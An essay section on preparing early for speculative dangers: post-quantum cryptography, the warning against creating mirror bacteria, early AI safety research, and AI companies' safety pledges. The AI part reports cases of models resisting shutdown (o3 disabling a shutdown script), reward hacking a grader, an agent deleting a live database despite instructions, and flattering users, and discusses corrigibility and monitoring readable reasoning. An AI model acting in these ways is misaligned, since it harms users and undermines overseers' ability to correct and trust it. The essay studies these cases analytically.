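It is too soon to say whether the whole plan works. Shor's mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet built a large enough quantum computer, so the new codes haven't been tested against one. If nobody ever builds one, much of the money will have been spent on a danger that never came, though some of the work would still be useful. Hudson argues in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that an organisation that knows where it uses encryption can respond faster when any code fails. He has an interest in the subject because he runs the company behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But GAO's findings suggest that many agencies don't know where they use encryption.

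The main benefit so far is time. If NIST had waited until 2026 to open the competition and had again taken eight years, the first standards would have come in 2034. Migration at the usual pace would then have finished between 2044 and 2054. Even without the 2006 conference, somebody would almost certainly have started before 2026, because governments care about their secrets and quantum computers were improving. So the early researchers probably brought the new codes forward by some years, though nobody can say how many.

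### Why this was easier than most cases

Cryptographers know from Shor's result exactly which codes to replace. OMB can list the vulnerable ones by name, and designers know what the replacements must withstand. The one large uncertainty left is whether and when someone will build a quantum computer that can break the old codes. By contrast, Fleming's forecast depended on what millions of patients would do, and the biologists at Asilomar didn't know whether the danger they feared was real.

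The codes are also fairly easy to replace. The new ones do the same jobs on the same computers, so a browser update can protect millions of people without their noticing. No large industry depends on RSA the way farmers came to depend on antibiotics. The new codes are about as fast as the old ones, but they take up more space. Regenscheid (2026), in a presentation for NIST, lists a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA as 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature. He warns that this may cause serious trouble where little data can be sent, as in satellite navigation or messages between cars.

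A trusted standards body mattered too. Two computers can't talk securely unless they use the same code, so a company that switches alone gains very little, and each company has a reason to wait for the others. NIST could end the waiting by choosing for them. It had the authority because American agencies must follow its standards, and an open competition gave people in other countries some reason to trust the result.

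Not everything can be moved to the new codes. Babbush and his colleagues estimate that more than 1.7 million bitcoins are protected by an early type of lock that leaves their public keys visible to anyone. Many of the owners have died or lost their private keys, and nobody else can move the coins. Whoever builds the first suitable quantum computer will be able to take the coins, unless bitcoin's users agree to destroy them first.

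## Mirror life: a warning about organisms that do not yet exist

A mirror organism would consist entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Biologists can only infer how one would behave, whereas cryptographers know what a large quantum computer could break. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make a mirror organism, asked that nobody do so without strong evidence that it was safe.

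### Why a mirror organism might be dangerous

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. In a mirror organism, all of these would be reversed. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution can't produce such an organism because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. A mirror organism could therefore come only from a laboratory.

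Molecules in the body work by fitting together, and a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. People can't digest left-handed glucose, though they can taste it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Drug researchers like mirror-image molecules because the body's enzymes struggle to break them down, so a drug made from them may last longer.

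Immune cells also detect microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. They cut the microbe's proteins into fragments and display these to other cells, which help to produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues infer in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body with little to stop it. One of them, David Relman, told The Scientist (*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*) that everyone would in effect have several severe immune deficiencies when exposed to this one kind of organism.

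The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outdoors. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many creatures that eat bacteria might leave them alone. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. New drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat all the infected plants and animals.

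### The warning and the people who signed it

The idea that mirror life could be dangerous dates back to at least 1992, when a group of scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", as Ireland (2026) recounts in *Danger in the mirror*. The observation had little visible effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for research that aimed "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

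Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous, and he began to worry seriously when making one started to look possible. Zimmer (2024) reports that he took his concerns to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy. The group that then formed included immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists, and most of its members doubted at first that the risk was large.

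The scientists who signed worked in nine countries. They included George Church; Craig Venter, who helped to sequence the human genome; and the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself. She told Zimmer that making one would have created "a second tree of life". She gave up the project in 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

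Adamala and colleagues asked governments and institutions not to permit research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, and asked funders to say publicly that they wouldn't pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making certain major components, such as a complete mirror genome, and suggested that governments consider new laws and some monitoring of what laboratories buy. They recommended no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for medicine, or on most research into synthetic cells.

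Adamala and colleagues propose a stricter standard than the Asilomar rules, which allowed many experiments in weakened bacteria. They reject even weakened mirror bacteria, because the safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, or somebody could remove them on purpose. This is the right standard if a single escape could be catastrophic, as in the worst of the cases Grace imagined for recombinant DNA.

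They estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least ten years away. Two of the signatories give a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, and Glickstein (2026) gives the same range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, two years after the warning. The British government's chief scientific adviser brought experts together to discuss mirror life in January 2025. Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records "some consensus" among them that mirror organisms were at least decades away, though they couldn't rule out a breakthrough. Two of the signatories took part, so the estimates may differ less than they appear to. The 10-to-30-year range runs from about the lead time Szilárd had when he took out his patent to about the time cryptographers have already had.

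### What has happened since

Scientists have mostly responded by holding meetings. One of the entreaties from the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 was that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Others have met in Manchester and in Singapore, the latter on 28 September 2026, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

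Some funders have gone further. Particle News reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that runs science programmes for donors, also refuses, and published its reasons in November 2025. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether any such funder will restrict mirror biology, or require oversight of it, by the end of 2030.

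UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, Ireland reports. The committee advises UNESCO and can't bind any government. WHO warned in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but it set no rules. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. In October 2026 The Straits Times was still calling for global rules, and no government appears to have made mirror life illegal.

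Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies hadn't declared a moratorium straight away. He thought a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe kept hearing that it was too early to act, and asked what signs would show that it no longer was. That seems like the right question for anyone who wants to wait, because people who can't say what would change their minds will probably wait too long.

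The signatories don't believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Earlier projects with that aim have shrunk or ended, but it isn't clear how much the warning contributed. Adamala, the clearest example of a scientist who stopped, did so before the warning appeared. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has continued to work towards a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Zhu's laboratory makes mirror molecules, so he hasn't gone against the main request, but some scientists want him to stop short of the ribosome.

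### The objections and the replies

Zhu is the best-known critic of a broad halt. He told MIT Technology Review that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" (*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, 2026). He and others think it is too soon to stop early research that may lead to new medicines. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, agrees that the risks deserve thought but says "we should not restrict research too early" (quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*).

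Adamala and colleagues also think mirror organisms are a long way off, so on this point the two sides disagree mainly about whether to act now. Zhu sees no need for haste, but the signatories think rules will be easier to agree on now, while hardly anyone's career or company depends on mirror life. As Collingridge's dilemma describes, acting early is usually risky because people may restrict something harmless and lose its benefits. That risk is small for mirror organisms if WHO is right that they offer few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition.

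Another objection is that the danger may be much smaller than the warning suggests. The British experts pointed out that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system but might also be unable to do some of the things that make ordinary bacteria harmful, such as invading cells. They didn't know which effect would be stronger, and they thought the bacteria might still do damage just by growing and taking up space and oxygen, as a tumour does. Some researchers add that immune systems may cope with reversed molecules better than the signatories fear, because certain sugars that the body uses to tell its own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species.

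Scientists can test some of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, and seeing whether the cells react. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such questions, and he calls the immune question "the next big thing scientists should be checking". In 2025 he and a colleague ran computer simulations which suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The immune experiments matter more than the simulations, because the case for a ban depends largely on immune evasion. Berger gave the lack of feedback as a reason against early work, but here planners can get some feedback years ahead, though they can't observe a whole organism.

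The blog essay *Mirror Life*, from September 2025, repeats an argument by Alexander Titus, who writes about biotechnology policy. He says that biologists have imagined many disasters since recombinant DNA, that people have called for bans each time, and that none of the disasters happened. This is a fair reason to doubt the next alarm. But the scientists of 1975 could loosen their rules as millions of experiments went well, and nobody can collect that kind of evidence about an organism whose first escape might be irreversible. The past false alarms are also weak evidence about the danger of mirror life, which comes from a mismatch with the immune system that ordinary engineered bacteria don't have.

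Critics have a stronger case that a badly drafted ban would block useful work. The British experts warned that research on treatments and new materials could stop if a government banned everything called mirror life research. Zhu writes that mirror enzymes might break down plastics. Adamala and colleagues reply that they do not want to restrict such molecules, and WHO says the molecules are "not a focus of concern", though possibly not free of risk. So nearly everyone would allow work on a single mirror protein, and very few people argue for making a mirror bacterium.

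The disagreement is about what lies between them, especially the mirror ribosome. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, because it could bring a mirror cell closer. Others want one because it would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture without using living cells. Fady told Ireland that he could accept a ribosome used for that purpose if nobody ever put it into a cell. WHO notes that some scientists think research should stop before anyone makes the ribosome itself.

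How much a ban on the mirror ribosome would hinder useful work depends on whether chemists can make enough mirror molecules without it. WHO expects that better chemical methods could meet the need, while the British experts said that chemists can't yet produce some of the most promising molecules on a large scale. They suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would allow the short strands used in medicine but prevent a complete genome. This limit would be easy to state, but it would hamper people who hope to store data in long strands of mirror DNA.

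### Whether to wait for signs of danger

People who accept the danger still disagree about how fast governments should make rules. Speakers at a debate in Geneva, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), favoured "adaptive governance", in which oversight changes as the science does. RAND researchers argued in a strategy for the US government that this would give little protection. They think there are few reliable warning signs and that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy would make rivals suspicious and couldn't keep the knowledge in one country.

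The two approaches can suit different rules. A rule about the ribosome will probably need revising as evidence arrives, so it suits adaptive governance, but a ban on mirror organisms has to be in place before anyone can make them. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) calls this a rare chance to keep a global threat from emerging. The diplomats of 1946 did not have that chance, because one country already had atomic weapons when they began negotiating.

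Most of this debate depends on people who had already reached a conclusion. The signatories organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. They may still be right, and the Academies' workshop covered benefits as well as risks. But the many conferences and statements are weaker evidence of independent agreement than they seem, and a few good experiments on immune cells would be more useful than another conference.

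### How much the scientists have given up

This case already shows that some experts will abandon a goal they care about ten years or more before they could reach it, even without an accident or a legal ban to prompt them. Szilárd couldn't get Joliot-Curie to withhold a result for even a few months. But the mirror-life researchers gave up little, since Adamala can continue her research on ordinary synthetic cells and no company was about to sell a mirror bacterium. The biologists who paused experiments in 1974 gave up more, because they could have done those experiments that week.

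It is too early to credit the restraint with keeping the world free of mirror bacteria, since nobody could have made one by December 2026 anyway. The harder test will come when the work is cheaper and more laboratories can do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each laboratory able to make a mirror bacterium has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody makes one within 20 years is about 18 percent if there is one such laboratory and 87 percent if there are ten. An informal understanding among a few specialists may be enough with one laboratory, but not with ten. RAND's researchers also expect that some people may reject the warning, or think they could control mirror life as a weapon.

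Mirror life is less open to Shulman's objection about famous cases, because people can record the forecasts, promises and refusals now, before anyone knows the outcome. But they may never learn whether the restraint was necessary. The British experts thought many of the risks would stay unknown unless somebody made a mirror organism, so if the ban works, tests on separate molecules may remain the best evidence available.

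## AI safety research begun before the systems existed, 2000–2020

Early AI safety research is easier to judge than the warnings about mirror life, because people can now compare some of its predictions with AI systems that hundreds of millions use. The research began in the early 2000s, when no computer could hold a sensible conversation. People can still judge it only in part, because what most worried its founders, losing control of AI far more capable than people, hasn't happened.

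MIRI, which commissioned Sinick's study, began in 2000. According to its 2024 strategy update, its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. It later spent several years building communities of people interested in risks from AI, and made mathematical research its main work only in 2013.

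### A theory of agents for any date

MIRI announced its plan for this research in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, with six supporting papers. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected the results to help people design safe systems whether smarter-than-human AI arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". On its web page for the agenda, MIRI said such systems might be many decades away. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought it riskier to make no preparations.

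Soares and Fallenstein compared their aim with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can search that many moves, but Soares and Fallenstein thought programmers needed the idea before they could justify any shortcut. They wanted an equally clear description of what a generally intelligent agent should do, so that people could later explain why a real one was safe without having to rely on tests and intuition.

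One of their problems was how to build an agent that lets people correct it, a property they called corrigibility. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job, and people can stop it by pressing a button. If it earns fewer than 10 points when stopped, it scores higher by blocking the button, and if it earns more than 10, it scores higher by pressing the button itself. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had worked on ways to give the agent the same score in both cases, which removes both incentives. But such an agent also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so if it loses a point by repairing a loose wire, it will leave the wire loose. Soares and Fallenstein called Armstrong's method a partial solution.

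Another problem concerned agents that design smarter successors. An agent might conclude that because its own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons in much the same way, the successor's reasoning must be sound too. Kurt Gödel and others showed in the 1930s that this argument leads to contradictions in formal logic.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new and largely unpublished programme. Its researchers were looking for a way to build AI without relying on gradient descent. Nearly all modern AI uses this method, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether this was because his team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong, but progress had been too slow for the time he thought was left.

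He wasn't judging the older theory of agents, which a few people at MIRI continued to develop. But MIRI did not try to expand that team in 2021 and 2022, and the team left in 2024. By then MIRI had prioritized policy and public communication over research. Its leaders thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments might be persuadable after all.

MIRI's leaders thus gave up on most of this research because they expected AI to arrive before the work could be finished, although they had chosen it to be useful whenever AI arrived. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AI would match or exceed people's general abilities, and their median answer was nine years. By that estimate, the 2014 agenda had a lead time of about 18 years, near the short end of the range MIRI had allowed for.

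Soares and Fallenstein predicted that capable agents would by default have reasons to resist being switched off, whatever their goals. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This matches the prediction, but it may have had a simpler cause, since o3 was trained on many tasks that rewarded it for finishing.

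Language models have made other parts of the agenda look dated. Soares and Fallenstein worried that an agent trained on examples of happy people might learn to value anything that looked happy, and fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. Today's models have learned from so much text that they can easily tell a doll from a person, and can infer that someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't want them to kidnap test subjects. But Soares and Fallenstein never claimed that a superintelligent system would misunderstand people. They warned that a system could understand what its makers intended without being built to pursue it, just as people understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable and still use contraceptives, and that problem is still open. The results about logic and successors have had no obvious use, because nobody builds today's models out of explicit goals and proofs.

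Probably very few people would have done this mathematics if MIRI hadn't. So far the work's most visible legacy is a set of questions and terms, such as "corrigibility", which Anthropic discusses in the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.

### Five failures of a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley looked for problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once and that would matter more as AI improved. They illustrated these problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. They gave no date for dangerous AI and thought that talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation.

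| Failure | The robot of 2016 | The nearest thing in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Deletes files that the task didn't involve |
| Reward hacking | Shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess | Cheats the program that marks its work |
| Too little oversight | Throws away things when nobody has time to check | Gives answers that users can't check |
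| Unsafe exploration | Tries a wet mop in an electrical socket | Tries out harmful actions while it is learning |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits in a factory | Answers a dangerous request because the wording is unusual |

Reward hacking has the clearest record. A reinforcement learning system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to earn more of it. The reward is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the designers want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach, because using more usually means cleaning more, may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues expected this to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, for the same reason that longer programs have more bugs. They already had examples, such as systems that won video games by exploiting glitches. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017)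 tested two standard algorithms on several such problems in very simple simulated worlds. Both became good at earning the reward they received but failed where it differed from what the designers wanted, because they had no mechanism for handling the difference.

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reported that it had asked o3 to make a program run faster. The model instead found the correct answer that the marking program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the clock used for timing. It knew enough about programming to see that nobody wanted this. The failure Amodei and colleagues had described was now occurring in some of the most capable models in the world, for roughly the reason they gave.

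In 2016, the difficulty with side effects was that a designer couldn't list everything a robot should avoid disturbing, such as every vase in a building. One suggestion was to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room when it started, but a robot trained that way would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

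Developers of language models have mostly been able to skip this problem, because their models already contain the information that people don't want their vases broken. That information doesn't always prevent damage. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's live database after he had told it not to change anything.

Unsafe exploration has mattered less than the paper's readers might have expected. A chat model does most of its learning from text and in simulated tasks before anyone uses it, so it has few chances to cause harm by trying out dangerous actions. The problem becomes serious again if companies let models practise on the real internet.

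These were good predictions, but fairly safe ones, since small versions of most of the failures already existed. The paper's influence is harder to show. Companies would have noticed reward hacking without it, because a coding model that cheats its tests is a bad product. The paper's most important effect may have been to give ordinary machine-learning researchers safety problems they could work on without believing in superintelligence. In 2014, Ord had made an exception for early research of this kind, which makes a subject respectable.

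### Learning from people's preferences

Amodei and colleagues also suggested making up for too little oversight by training a second model to predict how people would judge the robot's work, and asking people only occasionally. They proposed trying this on Atari video games, and within a year two of them had done something very close to it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train systems for tasks in which people can recognise good work but can't demonstrate it or write a rule for it.

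They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A neural network called the reward model learned to give each clip a score that fitted the answers. If it gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips score 3 and 1, for example, the probability that a person prefers the first is 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers it to 84 percent. Meanwhile, the agent practised earning high scores from the reward model, and people compared clips of what it had learned to do. These new comparisons kept the agent from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

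People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did. Contractors answered each question in three to five seconds, and most of the tasks needed between 15 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task nobody had a good rule for, from about an hour of human feedback.

The same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works on a language model if people compare two answers instead of two clips. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but his colleagues at OpenAI didn't finish their first project until 2019. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, only about five years after the work with clips. RLHF became a standard part of training chat models.

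Christiano never thought that RLHF would make advanced AI safe by itself, and he expected problems wherever people can't tell good results from bad. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study its failures and build better versions.

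This problem has since appeared. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that current models produce answers the user will find convincing, when he would prefer them to point out the weaknesses in their own arguments. He also suspects that they are getting better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, which may not mean they make fewer mistakes overall. Training a model to please its judges would probably produce this behavior.

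The games and simulated robots of 2017 became unimportant once language models arrived, but the method of training systems on people's comparisons became far more useful. Someone would almost certainly have developed it anyway, because earlier researchers had already trained simpler systems this way and companies soon had a commercial reason to do the same for chat models. Christiano and his colleagues probably brought the method forward by a few years at most.

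### An advantage that nobody planned

None of these three lines of work prepared for models that reason in readable text. Google researchers showed in 2022 that large language models solve more problems if they write out the steps first, and from 2024 companies trained models to do this at length. The companies wanted better answers, but the written reasoning also made the models easier to supervise. Ord described this to Wiblin as an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety.

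Researchers in MIRI's 2017 programme wanted to make parts of a machine's thinking transparent, and assumed they would have to abandon gradient descent to do so. Models trained by gradient descent later began to write some of their thinking in English. The text is an imperfect guide, since a model can leave out what determined its answer. This transparency may also not last, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it was weakening.

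Nobody in 2014 could have written a plan for AI systems that reason in readable text. But when these systems appeared, people were already employed to work out how to supervise AI, and they quickly saw the value of being able to monitor that reasoning. In July 2025, about forty researchers from rival companies, universities and nonprofits jointly asked developers to study how to preserve this ability. The general capacity to do safety research had become useful in a way that the people who built it hadn't foreseen.

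### The growth of the field

Much of that capacity developed after January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, and many of the recipients were academics who had not worked on AI safety before.

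There is no good count of AI safety researchers at the time. A list from September 2025 has 70 entries for groups doing technical safety research, and only five of those groups existed when the conference met. The list puts staff at the groups still active at about 620 full-time equivalents. Its compiler estimates that this number has grown by 21 percent a year, which implies about 90 people in 2015, though the small number of groups then suggests there were fewer.

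| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | About 300 | About 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | About 100 | About 500 |

These figures are rough, because they leave out many academics and most Chinese groups and include some people who work on AI safety only part-time. Some of the apparent growth may come from a more thorough search. Still, growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is faster than the 10 to 25 percent a year that Forethought estimated for effective altruism as a whole. It may even be too fast for the jobs available, since AI safety fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone.

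The conference and grants don't account for most of this growth. The number of researchers rose slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, as language models improved and made the subject seem urgent. Those improvements would have attracted many researchers even without the early efforts, which probably contributed a small group of experienced people who could teach newcomers and tell funders what was worth funding. In Ord's terms, the early efforts were growth that started early.

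### Whether early concern sped AI up

Some people who fear advanced AI think the early warnings did more harm than good, because the warnings inspired others to build it. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of DeepMind, met Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference that MIRI organised, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google, which had bought DeepMind, controlled the technology alone. In 2021 a group that included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because of disagreements over safety. The six people who published the preference-learning method in 2017 included one founder of DeepMind and two future founders of Anthropic.

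Altman wrote in 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have had a motive to say this, since Yudkowsky was a critic of his company, but Altman was one of the people who decided to start OpenAI, so his account is some evidence.

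A second version of the charge concerns RLHF. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at continuing text but much worse at doing what a user asked. RLHF helped turn such models into products. In a comment on Christiano's 2023 essay, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also guessed that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

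Christiano replied that RLHF mattered less than this. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built on a better model than the GPT-3 most people remembered, and he thought that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. Others in the discussion doubted that, and one pointed to the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users and may have been trained without RLHF. The comparison isn't good evidence, because no one outside the companies knew for certain how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

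The critic and those who replied disagreed less about the size of the effect than about how much it mattered. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. One reply estimated that transformative AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that all his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The critic thought the extra money would do several times more harm than average AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build general intelligence, and saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race between them. These are all guesses by people with a stake in the argument, but even with the critic's multiplier, the effect would be months rather than years.

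Participants in the discussion also considered how much credit or blame safety researchers deserve for RLHF. If nobody else would have developed it, the researchers are responsible for whatever it did to speed up AI. Even if others would have developed it anyway, participants argued, the researchers could have done good or harm by developing it earlier, and this seems right. If they brought RLHF forward by two years, they deserve credit for giving people two extra years to study its failures, and blame for two extra years of its commercial effects. Whether the credit outweighs the blame depends on how much people learned in that time.

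Christiano also argued that holding the method back would only have made later progress more sudden. People would have underestimated the models for longer, then invested more abruptly when someone showed what they could do. Gradual progress gives society more warning. But a delay also gives researchers and governments more time, and the argument is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

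The charge is harder to answer when it concerns the companies. Much of the underlying technology did come from people with no special interest in safety. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation, and OpenAI's first GPT model didn't come from its safety research. But very few investors in 2010 would fund an attempt to build general intelligence, and OpenAI was more willing than Google to spend heavily on large language models and release them to the public. OpenAI's founders, like Szilárd in 1939, feared that somebody worse would build the technology first, and the company they started added to the competition.

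In return, people who worried about AI gained influence over how some of the leading companies build it. Those companies employ safety researchers and publish policies about dangerous models, which they might not have done under other founders. Whether this influence is worth having AI arrive earlier depends partly on how well the companies keep these commitments when rivals are close behind.

Barnett and colleagues found a two-year gap between having enough computing power for GPT-4 and training it, which gives some idea of how large the acceleration could have been. Without OpenAI, the world might have waited several years longer, until Google or someone else spent the money, but falling costs would have made that choice easier every year. An acceleration of one to three years seems plausible, and no evidence rules out a much smaller one.

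## Rules and promises written before AI reached the level they address

From 2018, AI companies and European lawmakers also wrote down in advance what they or others must do once AI became powerful enough. OpenAI promised to help a safer rival, and later set rules for models it might rate "Critical". Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and the European Union drafted a law to set such requirements.

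These texts are not good evidence about planning decades ahead, because Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months and OpenAI rated a model Critical less than three years after writing the rules for such models. They are better evidence about whether people keep a promise once keeping it requires a sacrifice.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter in which it said it feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

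Nobody can measure this trigger, although it sounds precise. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances from outside and also decide whether the rival shared its values. If OpenAI's forecasters said 30 percent and the rival's said 70, the Charter has no way to settle the disagreement. A company can also find more faults in a rival's values when it has more to lose by helping.

OpenAI has not stopped competing with any other developer in order to help it. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, was the most obvious candidate, but OpenAI could argue that Anthropic wasn't ahead, or that neither company was close enough to AGI. So it is hard to say that OpenAI broke the promise.

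In 2018 the promise required OpenAI to give up very little, because it was a non-profit with no product to sell. The company's structure was supposed to make the promise easier to keep later. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the Charter clause alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to stop the company from risking a catastrophe for unlimited profit. The non-profit's board could also dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

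In October 2025 OpenAI restructured. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors but owns only about a quarter of the shares, and returns are no longer capped. Shareholders therefore have much more to lose if the company helps a rival. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version of the official mission statement no longer mentions safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring.

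In April 2026, Altman listed five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and the promise to stop competing wasn't among them. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June with the clause intact, so the company seems to have stopped relying on the promise without formally withdrawing it. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed, yet he didn't mention the clause. The closest item in his list is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further, which doesn't commit anyone to stop.

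### Anthropic's pledge to pause

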